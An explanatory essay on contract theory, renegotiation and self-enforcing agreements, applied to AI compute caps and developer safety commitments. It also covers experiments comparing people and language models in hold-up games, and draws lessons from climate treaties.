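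A clause forbidding renegotiation might not help, because the two parties who signed it could also agree to drop it. Some theorists think parties can commit to carrying out a wasteful threat, while others find this unrealistic when both would gain by cancelling it. Schmitz reports that Segal, and separately Hart and Moore, raised this objection in reply to Maskin and Tirole in 1999. Both replies showed that when renegotiation can't be ruled out, even elaborate contracts can be worthless, including when the parties can describe every contingency perfectly.

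For investments that benefit mainly the investor, their result holds only when the parties might end up trading any of a very large number of goods and the investment pays off for only one of them. An agreement about AI may be close to this, since the parties cannot tell which of many possible models and uses will matter. A contract about one building with a metered power supply is much simpler, so the result gives less reason to doubt that it would work.

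### Who decides when no term applies?

Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, assume that contracts have gaps and ask who should have the power to fill them. They distinguish specific rights, which a contract lists, from residual rights of control, which cover everything else. In their example, a publisher orders a fixed number of copies of a book and then finds that another print run would be profitable. The contract doesn't cover this, so whoever owns the press decides. If the printer owns it, the publisher has to pay for the printer's consent.

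The two will reach the same decision about printing under either owner if they can bargain freely. But ownership changes how they divide the gain, and so how much each is willing to invest beforehand. Grossman and Hart therefore favour giving control to the side whose investment matters more when the contract cannot specify that investment. The drawback is that the other side loses whatever control the first side gains.

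Suppose an agreement caps the computing power used for training but doesn't cover running finished models. The owner of the data centre then decides how much to run them, and a government that wants less has to offer something in return. If the agreement instead gives the government control over every use it does not mention, the developer needs permission to run them and will expect to offer something in return. A developer might accept this if it could trust the government to use that control only for safety. But Grossman and Hart point out that the holder of such residual rights cannot promise to intervene selectively. If the parties could have listed the proper occasions for intervening, they would have written them into the agreement as specific rights.

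Schmitz explains that in the standard model, joint control, where both sides must consent to anything outside the contract, is never the best arrangement, because giving one side sole control would strengthen that side's incentive to invest without weakening the other's. Later work found exceptions. Joint control can be best when the parties need to share know-how, since a party may keep its knowledge to itself unless it can veto how the other uses it. Similarly, a developer might tell a regulator more about its test results if the regulator could not act on them alone, though the regulator would then have less power to respond to alarming results.

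### Options, delay penalties and damages

An option is a right, but not an obligation, to do something at a price fixed in advance. Nöldeke and Schmidt (1995), in *Option Contracts and Renegotiation*, give the seller in Hart and Moore's model the right to decide whether to deliver, with one payment if it delivers and another if it does not. A court then needs to verify only whether the seller delivered. The paper shows that such a contract can lead to efficient investment and trade even though the parties may renegotiate, and that it does not need to control how they bargain. A seller who has cut its own costs gains more from its right to deliver, so it keeps the return on its investment even if the buyer takes everything that renegotiation adds.

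Who holds the option on a compute cap matters a great deal. A developer with the right to exceed the cap for 37.5 would use it after good or bad news, because it gains 50 either way, although the public's losses depend on the news. Suppose instead that the government has the right to lift the cap and collect 37.5, and the right to tighten it by paying 37.5. After good news, it will lift the cap, because the public loses only 25, and it will not pay to tighten it, because that would avoid at most 5 of harm. After bad news, it will pay to tighten the cap, because that avoids 45 of harm, and it will not lift it, because the public would lose 130. The cap moves in the right direction each time, and the court only has to check which right the government used and whether the money arrived.

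This works only if the government weighs the harm and the money as the public would. A minister short of funds might lift the cap after bad news if the payment went into this year's budget and the accidents were likely to come later. The government might also let an option lapse if it expected to do better by bargaining. For example, if the contract set the price of lifting the cap at 30, a government that could get 37.5 by bargaining would never use the option.

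*Renegotiation Design with Unverifiable Information* (Aghion, Dewatripont and Rey, 1994) proposes a contract that also controls the bargaining. The contract fixes what happens if talks fail and gives one side all the bargaining power. It can do the latter by penalizing the other side for delay or, equivalently, by requiring it to post a financial "hostage", a deposit refunded later without interest. If a developer has deposited $1 billion and could earn 5% a year on it elsewhere, each day of talks costs it about $137,000, so it will tend to settle quickly on the government's terms. If the government had all the bargaining power, it would collect 50 for lifting the cap and pay only 30 for tightening it. If the developer had all the power, it would pay 25 to have the cap lifted and collect 45 to have it tightened.

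The side with the bargaining power has a strong reason to invest because it keeps all of the extra gain, and Aghion and colleagues use the default terms to give the other side a reason to invest too. Schmitz doubts that parties can fix the bargaining so firmly in advance. Giving one side all the power usually means letting it make a final offer, and he asks why anyone would believe that it would walk away from a worthwhile deal if the other side refused. If such threats are credible, the parties could just as well have used the threat of closing the data centre to make each other tell the truth.

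The most familiar remedy is to make whoever breaks the contract pay damages. Edlin and Reichelstein showed in 1996 that a plain fixed-price contract with ordinary remedies for breach can lead to efficient investment if the investment benefits the investor itself. The contract has to guarantee the right amount of trade. If it guarantees too little, Schmitz explains, the investor invests too little because it must share the return on any expansion of trade with the other side. If it guarantees too much, the investor invests too much because it also prepares for trade that will turn out not to be worthwhile. A developer with a very high guaranteed cap might overbuild because extra capacity would let it demand more for agreeing to a tighter limit.

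Damages equal to the other side's loss would also work well after either good or bad news, if a court could measure that loss. The developer would owe 25 for exceeding the cap after good news and 130 after bad news, so it would exceed the cap only after good news. A government that tightened the cap would owe 30. But a court can estimate the developer's lost surplus from its accounts, while the public's loss is the expected cost of accidents that have not happened yet. Damages are therefore likely to protect the developer against tightening better than they protect the public against loosening.

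### Spending that makes the other side safer

Options and damages have worked mostly for investments that benefit the investor. A data centre is largely such an investment, since the developer collects the earnings. Spending on safeguards mainly benefits the public, and economists call an investment that benefits the other party "cooperative". Che and Hausch showed in 1999 that if the parties split the gains from renegotiation, no contract leads to efficient cooperative investment, and their best option may be to have no contract.

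Leaving the news aside, the data-centre example shows why. Suppose the developer could spend 5 on safeguards that no court could verify and that would cut the expected harm by 12. If a contract already lets it run the site under the cap, the public receives the whole 12 without needing to pay for it, so the developer does not spend the 5. If there is no contract and the site must stay closed until the two sides agree, the safeguards add 12 to the total they split. The developer gets half of that, 6, so spending the 5 is worthwhile.

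Without a contract, though, the developer would not have built the data centre. Running the site under the cap is worth 100 more to the two sides together than closing it. The developer would get its resale value of 40 plus half of that gain, or 90, which is less than the 100 it cost to build. The contract persuades the developer to build, but it also removes the developer's reason to spend money on safety that nobody can check.

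The developer still has some incentive to work on safeguards under the contract. It would recover half the benefit of a safeguard that worked only once the cap was lifted, because the safeguard would make lifting the cap less harmful to the public. Schmitz also notes that efficient cooperative investment by one side is possible if the bargaining procedure gives one party the whole gain from renegotiation. If an inspector can verify the safeguards, the contract can simply require them. Better ways of checking safety work may therefore improve such contracts more than better drafting would.

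### What people and language models did

An experiment with people suggests the theory is too pessimistic about contracts the parties can renegotiate. Hoppe and Schmitz (2011), in *Can contracts solve the hold-up problem?*, recruited 960 participants for the hold-up game described earlier, in which a seller can spend 8 to raise a product's value to the buyer from 10 to 22. Each pair played once, under one of several contracts. Yao and colleagues later tested the same contracts on their two language models, with 288 games per contract.

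| Contract | After the seller's decision | Pairs of people in which the seller invested | Pairs of language models in which the seller invested |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The buyer names a price, and the seller accepts or refuses | 41.5% (22 of 53) | 0% |
| Fixed price | The sale takes place at 15 | 23.4% (15 of 64) | 0% |
| Option | The buyer may buy at 15, and otherwise there is no sale | 90.9% (50 of 55) | 100% |
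| Renegotiable option | The buyer may buy at 15 or offer a different price | 67.2% (43 of 64) | 0% |

Under the fixed price, the seller receives 15 whether or not it invests, so a selfish seller would save the 8 that investing costs. The buyer would then pay 15 for something worth 10, and every language model in the buyer's role refused to sign. The plain option works because the buyer will pay 15 only for the improved product. A seller that invests makes the sale and earns 7 after the cost of investing.

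In theory, the renegotiable option should fail because a buyer who lets it lapse can hold up the seller as if there were no contract. The language models playing the seller predicted this and never invested. But two thirds of the human sellers invested, far more than without a contract. Still, the chance of renegotiation lowered investment by about 24 percentage points compared with the plain option.

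Hoppe and Schmitz suggest that the renegotiable option helped because the contract acted as a reference point, an idea that Hart and Moore proposed in 2008. On this view, the terms people sign shape what they feel entitled to. A seller who has signed a contract that mentions 15 feels cheated by an offer of 1 and may refuse it out of anger. In a richer setting than this game, the seller may instead do the work badly. A buyer who expects such a reaction, or who also thinks of 15 as the proper price, will offer more. Hoppe and Schmitz argue that an ordinary concern for fairness does not explain the result. The buyer is free to set the price both with the renegotiable option and without a contract, so people who cared about the other side's payoff would invest equally often in both cases.

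Hoppe and Schmitz wrote in an earlier working paper, with 490 participants, that reference points can explain the result, but in the published article they wrote only that reference points might explain it. Bartling and Schmidt (2012) tested the idea more directly in *Reference Points in Renegotiations*, using another experiment with buyers and sellers. They found that an initial contract had a large effect on how people later renegotiated.

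The language models showed no sign of a reference point. Yao and colleagues ran another 288 games in which they mentioned 15 as a common but non-binding price, and again no seller invested. Removing the instruction to maximise profit changed no investment decisions under the contracts they retested. They also tested whether the models had merely learned that options encourage investment, by lowering the option price until the buyer would want even the unimproved product. Investing then only added to the seller's costs, and none of the 48 sellers invested. So at least under the option, the models seem to have worked out the payoffs. A separate check for a different rule of thumb used only nine games, all with Claude Opus 5.5 as the seller.

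The comparison has limits. The people and the models played under different conditions, and neither had a reputation to protect or expected to meet the other side again, whereas a developer and a government would have reputations at stake and expect further dealings. Still, the experiments suggest that it may matter who renegotiates. An agreed cap might act as a reference point for the officials and managers who negotiated it, so that they would see a demand for 50% more computing power as a broken promise even if the law allowed it. Ten years later, their successors may attach no such meaning to the cap. A company that hands the negotiation to an AI agent with instructions to maximise profit may lose that restraint from the start.

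## What holds an agreement together when no court can enforce it?

Courts cannot enforce compute caps between governments or most safety pledges. These agreements last only if they are self-enforcing, meaning that each party would lose more than it gained by breaking them. In *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, Telser (1980) states that a party stops complying if and only if its immediate gain from stopping exceeds the expected present value of its gains from continuing. Nobody outside the agreement decides whether a breach occurred or how much harm it did.

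Jonathan Levin's 2003 article *Relational Incentive Contracts* shows that when no court enforces payments, two parties can credibly promise each other no more than the discounted value of what their relationship will earn them beyond their outside options. If that value is $2 billion, neither should believe a promise to pay $3 billion.

By this measure, the data centre owner in the earlier example has a strong reason to keep the relationship going, because it would lose its $9 billion quasi-rent by leaving. The government has less reason to do so once the site is built, unless it wants the developer's next investment.

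### Restraint between two rivals

Suppose two rival states have each promised to stay under a compute cap. Every year, each state chooses whether to restrain itself or race, and its payoff depends on both choices.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State restrains | 3 | 0 |
| State races | 4 | 1 |

In a single year, the two states face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 each would get if neither raced.

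Repetition can change the outcome if neither state knows when the dealings will end. Suppose each restrains itself until the other races, and then races for ever. Let δ be the discount factor, the weight a state gives to a payoff one year later. A state that always restrains itself gets 3 a year, worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. A state that breaks the cap gets 4 once and 1 in every later year, worth 4 + δ/(1 − δ). Restraint pays if

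3/(1 − δ) ≥ 4 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 4 − 3δ, so δ must be at least 1/3.

Suppose both states have built more data centres than the cap lets them use. A state that breaks the cap can switch on its idle chips at once, which raises its payoff for racing while its rival shows restraint from 4 to 5. The payoff for mutual racing stays at 1, because the extra capacity on each side cancels out. The condition becomes 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, so δ must be at least 1/2. Idle capacity makes the agreement harder to keep, even though neither state's aims or information have changed.

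### Why the threat may not be believed

Racing forever would punish both states. After a breach, the violator could propose that they overlook it and return to restraint, and the victim would have good reason to agree, since both would get 3 a year instead of 1. A state that expects forgiveness has no reason to fear punishment for a breach, so the agreement fails from the start.

Ray's (2006) lecture notes, *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, show how renegotiation can undermine an agreement in a game with two rounds. In the first round, each player gets 4 by cooperating, and a player who cheats gets 5. The second round has two stable outcomes, one giving each player 3 and the other giving each player 1. The players can deter cheating by agreeing to play the worse outcome if anyone cheats, because a cheat gains 1 now and loses 2 later. But if they can talk again before the second round, they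 will choose the better outcome whatever happened earlier. A cheat then loses nothing in the second round, so the players can't sustain the first-round cooperation they wanted.

Game theorists call a plan subgame-perfect if no single party would gain by departing from it at any point, including after a breach. This is the usual test of a threat, and racing forever passes it because a state that restrained itself alone would get 0 instead of 1. But the test doesn't cover whether the two states would depart from the plan together.

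In *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, Farrell and Maskin (1989) call a subgame-perfect plan weakly renegotiation-proof if it never leads the parties to a point where another part of the same plan would make both of them strictly better off. A plan that punishes a violation with permanent racing fails this test, because once the racing starts, both states would rather return to the part of the plan in which they restrain themselves.

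Farrell and Maskin's definition is a compromise about how much the past can matter. Past conduct can determine which party does well next, but it cannot hold the parties to something both would rather abandon. If parties ignored the past completely, as one might argue they should because it cannot be changed, no threat would work.

### A punishment that the victim wants to carry out

A better punishment makes the violator restrain itself for one year while the victim races. After that, both restrain themselves again. When both sides have idle capacity, the victim gets 5 during the punishment but only 3 if it forgives early, so it will refuse to forgive.

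The violator must also be willing to accept the punishment. If it accepts, it gets 0 this year and 3 next year. If it races instead, it gets 1 this year and 0 next year, when it must serve the punishment. Its payoffs are the same after that, so it accepts if 3δ ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 1/3.

To deter a breach, the punishment must take away at least as much as a state gains by breaching. A state that keeps to the cap gets 3 this year and 3 next year, while one that breaks it gets 5 and then 0. A state will therefore keep to the cap only if 3 + 3δ ≥ 5, which means the discount factor δ must be at least 2/3. This is the stricter of the two conditions, so it sets the minimum for the agreement, compared with a minimum of 1/2 under the threat to race for ever.

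The difference comes from the length of the punishment, and a longer punishment can narrow it. If the violator has to restrain itself alone for two years, deterrence requires 3 + 3δ + 3δ² ≥ 5, or δ of at least about 0.46. But a violator that refuses can collect 1 and start the two years again, so it accepts the punishment only if 3δ² ≥ 1, or δ of at least about 0.58. This second condition now sets the threshold because it requires a higher δ.

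Farrell and Maskin report a result by Eric van Damme that in the prisoner's dilemma, sustaining cooperation need not require more patience when the players can renegotiate. In this example, the two states could toss a coin after each year of punishment to decide whether it continues. At a discount factor of 1/2, this punishment gives the violator exactly the same expected payoff as racing forever, so it deters a breach equally well, and the victim still profits from every year of it.

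How demanding the 2/3 threshold is depends on how long the rival takes to respond to a breach. A state that discounts the future at 10% a year has a discount factor of 0.91 if the response takes one year, but 0.62 if it takes five. A 30% chance each year that the agreement stops mattering would lower the one-year factor from 0.91 to 0.64, which is below the threshold. The one-year punishment would then fail, but the two-year punishment would still work.

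### When the victim does not want to race

Farrell and Maskin's general condition explains why the one-year punishment is credible. Suppose an agreement gives the two parties average payoffs v₁ and v₂. To punish party 1, they need a pair of actions that gives party 1 less than v₁, even if it cheats on the punishment, and gives party 2 at least v₂. Punishing party 2 requires a pair with the roles reversed. If both pairs exist, sufficiently patient parties can sustain the agreement. Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon found an error in Farrell and Maskin's proof and corrected it using slightly stricter conditions in *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"* (2019). The thresholds above come from direct calculation, so they do not depend on that proof.

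In the example, a violator that cheats on its punishment gets 1, less than 3, and the victim gets 5, more than 3. The condition is harder to meet in other settings. Farrell and Maskin study two firms that want to share a monopoly profit. If the firms compete on quantity, their agreement can be weakly renegotiation-proof only if each gets at least a ninth of the profit. If they compete on price, each needs almost a third. A firm with a very small share is hard to punish without also hurting the partner that gets nearly all the profit. A very lopsided agreement between developers might fail for the same reason.

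A state that accepted the cap because it feared accidents in its own data centres might not want to race even when its rival holds back. Suppose a year of racing alone is worth only 2 to it. This state would never break the cap, but it also couldn't credibly threaten to punish a rival's racing with a year of its own, because forgiving the rival would earn it 3. It would need a penalty that benefits it, such as a payment.

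The same applies to a developer and its government. Even if the government would rather close a data centre than tolerate a breach, both would be better off returning to the cap than going through with the closure. A temporary levy is more credible than closure because the public gains from collecting it.

### What if racing becomes more dangerous?

Suppose new evidence of danger lowers the payoff from mutual racing from 1 to 0.5, while racing against a restrained rival still pays 5. If each state threatens to race forever once the other breaks the agreement, restraint now requires 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + 0.5δ, and the threshold falls from 0.50 to 0.44. The lower threshold makes the agreement safer only if the states believe the threat, which is now harder to believe because each state would gain 2.5 a year by forgiving, compared with 2 before.

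Under the one-year punishment, the threshold stays at 2/3. The two states never race at the same time, either under the agreement or during the punishment, so the cost of mutual racing does not affect the condition for deterrence. It matters only when a violator decides whether to accept its punishment. The violator now accepts if 3δ ≥ 0.5, which requires a discount factor of at least 1/6.

Danger can still help by making violators willing to accept longer punishments. With mutual racing at 0.5, a violator will accept two years of restraint if δ is at least 0.41. Deterrence requires a higher δ, at least 0.46, so the threshold falls from 0.58 to 0.46.

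| Punishment after a breach | No idle capacity | Idle capacity | Idle capacity and more dangerous racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both race for ever | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Violator restrains itself alone for one year | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Violator restrains itself alone for two years | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.46 |

Each figure is the lowest discount factor at which the agreement holds, assuming the parties carry out the punishment. The first row is the least reliable.

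### Why theorists disagree about the definition

Weak renegotiation-proofness is easy to satisfy. Even a plan for both states to race every year, whatever happens, meets it, because the plan contains nothing better for them to switch to. Farrell and Maskin therefore define a strongly renegotiation-proof agreement as a weakly renegotiation-proof one that no other such agreement improves on for both parties at any point. Mutual restraint with the one-year punishment also meets this stricter standard, since no available outcome would make both states better off, even during the punishment. But some games have no strongly renegotiation-proof agreement, including Farrell and Maskin's model of price-competing firms when the firms are very patient.

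Bernheim and Ray (1989), in *Collective dynamic consistency in repeated games*, independently arrived at the same weak definition, which they call internal consistency. They differ from Farrell and Maskin over how to compare agreements. As Farrell and Maskin describe it, Bernheim and Ray let the parties reject a tempting alternative if that alternative is open to the same kind of objection, perhaps through a chain of further alternatives. At least one set of agreements always survives this test. Farrell and Maskin doubt that this reasoning would persuade parties who could both gain by switching, but they concede it is hard to do better.

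Bernheim and Ray's approach can produce odd predictions. In the prisoner's dilemma, for some payoffs and intermediate discount factors, the only consistent agreements cycle between different kinds of behaviour. Ray's notes show how such breakdowns arise, using the example of a lender who can choose which of two projects a borrower invests in. The lender earns the same from both, so the threat to impose the worse one is believable and supports larger loans. The loans grow as we work back from the last period, until they are too large for the worse project. The threat then disappears, and the loan falls back to its original size.

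Ray objects to the weak definition even on its own terms. If the parties accept a set of plans for the future, the threat of switching between those plans may support a better deal today. That deal may make some of the original plans worth renegotiating, in which case the set was never consistent.

Other theorists disagree about what renegotiation does to the original agreement. Farrell and Maskin assume that a new plan replaces the old one once both parties accept it. Peter DeMarzo assumes instead that the old agreement remains a social norm, and that either party can insist on returning to it. In Geir Asheim's version, this can deter forgiveness. A victim could pretend to forgive, exploit the violator's restraint, and then insist on the original terms, which don't punish departures that both parties agreed to. A violator who foresees this may prefer to be punished.

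A written treaty might have that sort of authority if it acts as a reference point, as contracts seemed to in the experiments with people. But if both governments want to cancel a damaging punishment, they can amend the treaty, so it seems safer to rely on punishments that one of them wants to carry out.

### Paying for forgiveness

The one-year punishment gives the victim 5 and the violator 0, a total of 5. Forgiveness would give them 3 each, a total of 6. If the states can make payments, the violator can therefore pay the victim to forgive it. The violator would pay up to 3, and the victim would accept anything above 2.

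Miller and Watson model this kind of negotiation explicitly, including what the parties do if they fail to agree, and find that how well the parties can do depends critically on their relative bargaining power. The restraint example shows why in simplified form. A breach gains 2 now, so a payment of p next year deters it only if δp ≥ 2, where δ is the discount factor. If the states have equal bargaining power, they settle on a payment of 2.5, and the minimum δ rises from 2/3 to 0.8. If one state has all the power, it collects 3 when its rival breaches, which deters the rival if δ is at least 2/3. But it pays only 2 when it breaches the agreement itself, which does not deter it at any δ below 1.

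A longer punishment would help, because the stronger state would have to give up more to escape it. But a state that expects to dominate every later negotiation is harder to hold to an agreement, and both states may know this when they sign.

How an agreement can be reopened also matters. In the model of *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, one player may get the chance to propose a new plan at the end of each period. The players can agree in advance that if one proposes forgiveness and the other refuses, the proposer will do worse and the refuser will do better. A punishment that hurts both sides may then survive because neither wants to propose ending it.

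### More than two parties

When an agreement has more parties, punishing one violator usually means that many innocent parties give up the benefits of cooperation. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) studies this with two models, one of them a repeated game with a renegotiation-proof treaty. Both suggest that when many countries share a resource, a treaty can do little to improve on what they would do alone.

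Barrett (1997), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, derives an exact limit in a simpler game among N identical countries. If z countries cooperate, each of them gets dz − c, where c is the cost of cooperating, and each of the others gets bz. After a breach, the violator cooperates for one period while everyone else stops. The others then get b each, since only one country is cooperating. If they forgave the violator, they would get dN − c each. They will carry out the punishment only if b is at least dN − c, so full cooperation requires

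N ≤ (b + c)/d.

Two countries can always meet this condition, but three may be too many. The limit is two countries when b and d equal 3 and c equals 4, and 150 when b and d equal 1 and c equals 149.

Treaties that can hold many members achieve the least. In one case, 150 countries would gain 446 each from full cooperation, but no more than two can sustain it. When cooperation is this valuable, countries that kept the agreement would lose too much by suspending cooperation to punish one that broke it. In the case where a treaty can hold many members, the 150 countries gain only 1 each from full cooperation.

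Barrett also shows that compliance alone would not solve the problem, because countries can decline to sign. In a version of his model where every country keeps any treaty it signs, only two out of five sign when b, c and d have the values of the first case. The model assumes that countries are identical and that nobody can withhold the treaty's benefits from outsiders. A compute treaty could perhaps reserve some benefits, such as access to chips, for its members. Barrett credits the threat of trade sanctions with persuading countries to join the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer.

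Later models sustain agreements among more countries by having fewer of them punish a breach. *Literature Review of Repeated Game Analyses on International Environmental Agreements* (Fujita and Takashima, 2016) describes a 2008 strategy by Froyn and Hovi in which only a chosen number of countries respond to a violation. Where Barrett's limit is two countries, one punishing country is enough to hold 150 together. The violator gains 1 by breaking the treaty. The next year, the chosen country stops cooperating, which raises its own payoff by 1 and lowers every other country's by 3. The violator therefore loses more than it gained, and the punishing country has no incentive to forgive.

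The other 148 innocent countries do want to forgive, because punishment makes them lose 444 in total while the chosen country gains only 1. The treaty is renegotiation-proof only if the chosen country can veto forgiveness and the others cannot buy its consent. Barrett found that smaller groups of punishers could not raise his limit if all the innocent countries had to prefer punishment, or if they could compensate one another. So the larger numbers depend on who must agree to forgive a breach, which drafters can partly control.

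In 2009, Asheim and Holtsmark extended the approach to countries that can choose how much to cut their emissions and whose costs rise faster as the cuts deepen. According to Fujita and Takashima, the 2009 work found that all countries can take part in a treaty with deep cuts if the discount factor is high enough. When countries take a long time to detect and punish a breach, only a shallow treaty may hold. The first commitment period of the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases lasted five years, and under its reporting rules countries would have learned of a breach no earlier than two to three years after that. At a discount rate of 10%, a gain or loss eight years away counts for less than half its value.

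A 2006 paper by Asheim and colleagues finds that two regional treaties can hold more than twice as many countries as a single treaty, because only countries in the violator's region respond to a breach. An agreement would be easiest to sustain between two states with most of the world's AI computing power, since Barrett's limit never excludes a pair.

An agreement among more than two parties has a further problem, because some members might strike a deal that leaves out the rest. If three developers jointly pledged restraint, they would have to worry about two of them agreeing to race. Farrell and Maskin doubt that their definitions are right for more than two parties for this reason. Ali and Liu (2026) have since developed a framework for repeated dealings in which groups can act together, and identify settings where future rewards and punishments deter a group from defecting.

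### A model of AI safety commitments

The theories so far assume that parties work out their best move. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) instead simulates a population of developers that tend to copy whichever strategies earn the most. Pairs of developers race towards a large prize. In each round, a safe developer gives up 1 unit of payoff and moves at normal speed, while an unsafe one gives up nothing and moves 1.5 times as fast. An unsafe winner may lose everything it has earned in a disaster.

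At that speed, the model's outcome depends on the chance of disaster. Below one third, racing is both more profitable for each developer and better for the population as a whole. Above about 78%, safety is better on both counts. In between, the population would do better with safety, but developers drift towards racing.

Before they race, two developers can promise each other that they will act safely. The promise takes effect only if both agree, and a developer that refuses can race without penalty. If one developer breaks the promise, either its rival or an outside institution slows that developer down. A developer that punishes its rival also loses some speed.

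When developers can slow a rival a lot while losing little speed themselves, punishing all unsafe conduct makes them too cautious in the low-risk zone. Voluntary promises avoid this because developers that want to take risks there don't promise. In the middle zone, promises lead to more safety than punishment alone, especially when punishing a rival slows the punisher as much as the rival. But when punishment is that inefficient, developers that promise safety and then race may also persist. Punishment by an institution gives broadly similar results.

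The case for letting developers opt out depends on the model's assumption that a disaster destroys only the unsafe developer's own earnings. If a disaster also harmed the public, racing could be the worse outcome at risks far below one third, and a developer that declined to promise would still face no penalty.

The model also assumes that some developers always slow down a partner that breaks its promise, even though this slows them down too. They cannot accept an apology or a payment instead, so the model does not test whether the threat would hold if developers could renegotiate. The model leaves out sunk capital as well. Its developers do not build data centres, hold idle chips or owe money to lenders, and their gain from breaking a promise does not grow with what they have already spent.

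## What happens when the parties keep investing under the agreement?

Countries that sign a climate treaty keep building power plants while it is in force, and what they build affects what each can demand at the next negotiation. Economists who study these treaties have the most developed theory of limits that parties renegotiate after investing. Their models are about emissions, so applying them to AI is an inference.

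### Windmills and the next negotiation

*Climate Contracts* (Harstad, 2012) finds that countries invest too little in clean technology when a treaty is short or close to expiry. An earlier draft, *Incomplete Contracts in Dynamic Games* (Harstad, 2010), sets out the reasoning. Each country can get energy by burning fossil fuel, which harms everyone, or by building clean capacity such as windmills. In every period, it decides how much to build, then how much to emit. A treaty can limit emissions but cannot dictate investment, because outsiders would find it hard to verify. The Kyoto Protocol also limited emissions and left technology to each government.

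Harstad assumes that governments keep the limits they ratify, perhaps because voters or courts at home hold them to account. In the model, countries respond only to current levels of pollution and technology, so they don't punish one another for past conduct.

When countries negotiate emissions limits after they have built, having built more puts a country at a disadvantage. A country with many windmills can cut its emissions cheaply, so the others ask it to make the largest cut, while a country with few can say that cuts would hurt it and get a looser limit. In the model, every country ends up using the same amount of energy however much it has built. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad, 2024), a survey of the theory, cites a 2008 newspaper report in which leaders seeking concessions complained that Denmark had a built-in advantage because it already used more renewable energy. The complaint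 shows that governments make this argument, but not that anyone built less because of it.

We can see how much damage this can do in a small version of the model with three identical countries that each want 12 units of energy. Clean capacity costs 3 a unit and lasts for one period. Each country loses half the square of its energy shortfall and half the square of the three countries' total emissions.

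| | Total clean capacity | Total emissions | Cost to each country |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 12 | 6 | 48 |
| Treaty negotiated after building | 6 | 3 | 51 |
| Treaty negotiated before building | 26 | 1 | 31 |

The late treaty halves emissions, but the countries expect it and build half as much wind power, so they run short of energy and end up worse off than with no treaty. They would all gain by ruling out negotiations in advance. But once the windmills are built, all three prefer a treaty to none, so they negotiate.

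In *The Dynamics of Climate Agreements* (2008), Harstad stated without qualification that a sequence of short treaties makes everyone worse off. In his 2024 survey, he says that such a sequence can make everyone worse off, and is more likely to when many countries take part and the technology lasts a long time. With only two countries, the late treaty in this example would be exactly as good as no treaty.

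A treaty that sets limits for several periods in advance avoids most of the problem. Until the last period, each country knows its next limit and builds the efficient amount. In the last period, whatever it builds will weaken its position in the coming negotiation. If a unit costs 3 and will save the three countries 1.5 in spending after the treaty expires, its net cost to the group is 1.5. But the builder expects to keep only a third of that saving, or 0.5, so its own net cost is 2.5, and it builds less than the efficient amount. This problem would disappear if the technology wore out before the treaty expired.

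### A limit stricter than anyone expects to keep

A strict emissions limit encourages countries to build windmills, because they need another source of energy. Harstad therefore finds that limits should be tighter in short treaties, and towards the end of long ones, than would be ideal once the windmills are built. At that point, all the countries would like to relax the limits.

In Harstad's model, countries still have a reason to build windmills when the limit may later be relaxed, as long as the strict limit remains the default. This is because a country with few windmills badly needs a looser limit and has to compensate the others to get one, while a country with plenty can live with the strict limit and is in no hurry to change it.

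When three countries split the gains from renegotiation equally, a country that builds another unit gets a third of the joint benefit, plus two thirds of any improvement in its own position under the default. At the efficient level of investment, the joint benefit equals the unit's cost of 3, so the country's share is 1. If the default is so strict that another unit of energy would be worth 3 to the country under it, the better bargaining position adds 2. The country then recovers its whole cost and builds the efficient amount, after which all three agree to relax the limit.

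From outside, it looks like bad faith when governments keep announcing strict limits and then loosening them, and Harstad notes that an observer could mistake this for time inconsistency. *The Political Economy of Weak Treaties* (Battaglini and Harstad, 2020) gives a less flattering explanation for similar behaviour. In its model, leaders who want to be re-elected negotiate overambitious treaties that may never take full effect, and the paper presents preliminary evidence for this. One way to tell the two explanations apart is to check whether countries that prepared badly give anything up in return for looser limits. If they don't, the strict default is not working as it does in Harstad's model.

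The efficient result also needs several assumptions:

- Governments keep to the limits unless all of them agree to a change.
- Countries are alike except in the technology they start with, and nobody can opt out.
- Each unit of clean capacity costs the same, and renegotiation costs nothing.
- A country gains more from its own investment than each other country does. If the others gain just as much, no default can produce efficient investment.

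Harstad thinks trade negotiators already do something similar. When the Doha round of trade talks broke down, the existing trade agreements stayed in force. The Kyoto commitments, by contrast, were due to expire in 2012, so no agreement would be in place if the parties failed to negotiate a new one.

Expectations can also be self-fulfilling if the government cannot fully commit to a limit. *Emission caps and investment in green technologies* (Biais and Landier, 2025) presents a model in which firms that expect a cap invest heavily in clean technology. This makes further investment cheaper, so the government becomes willing to impose the cap. If firms expect no cap, they invest little, the technology remains expensive, and the government does not impose one.

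### How long a treaty lasts and who joins

If hold-up were the only concern, the best treaty would last forever, but nobody knows what the right limits will be in several decades. Harstad finds that the best treaty lasts longer when technology is durable or its benefits spread to other countries, and ends sooner when the future is more uncertain. If outsiders can verify the relevant new information, the treaty's limits can depend on it and the treaty need not expire.

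The length of a treaty also affects who joins. Barrett's limit on membership came from the difficulty of punishing a breach, but participation can be low even if every member complies. In a standard model with suitable units, a country that leaves a treaty with m members saves (m − 1)²/2 by not cutting its emissions and loses m − 1 because each remaining member makes a smaller cut. In a treaty with four members, a country that leaves saves 4.5 and loses 3, so one of them leaves. With three members, the saving and the loss are both 2, so no member gains by leaving, and three is the largest stable number.

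Battaglini and Harstad (2012), in *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements*, find that hold-up can encourage countries to join a treaty. Suppose a country that everyone expected to join stays out. The others could sign a long treaty without it, or a short one in the hope that it joins next time. If they choose the short treaty, the members invest less while they wait, which also hurts the country that stayed out. This gives it a reason to join at once, and the full group then signs a long treaty that avoids the hold-up. If the treaty could specify investment as well as emissions, the threat of a short treaty would disappear and most countries would free-ride.

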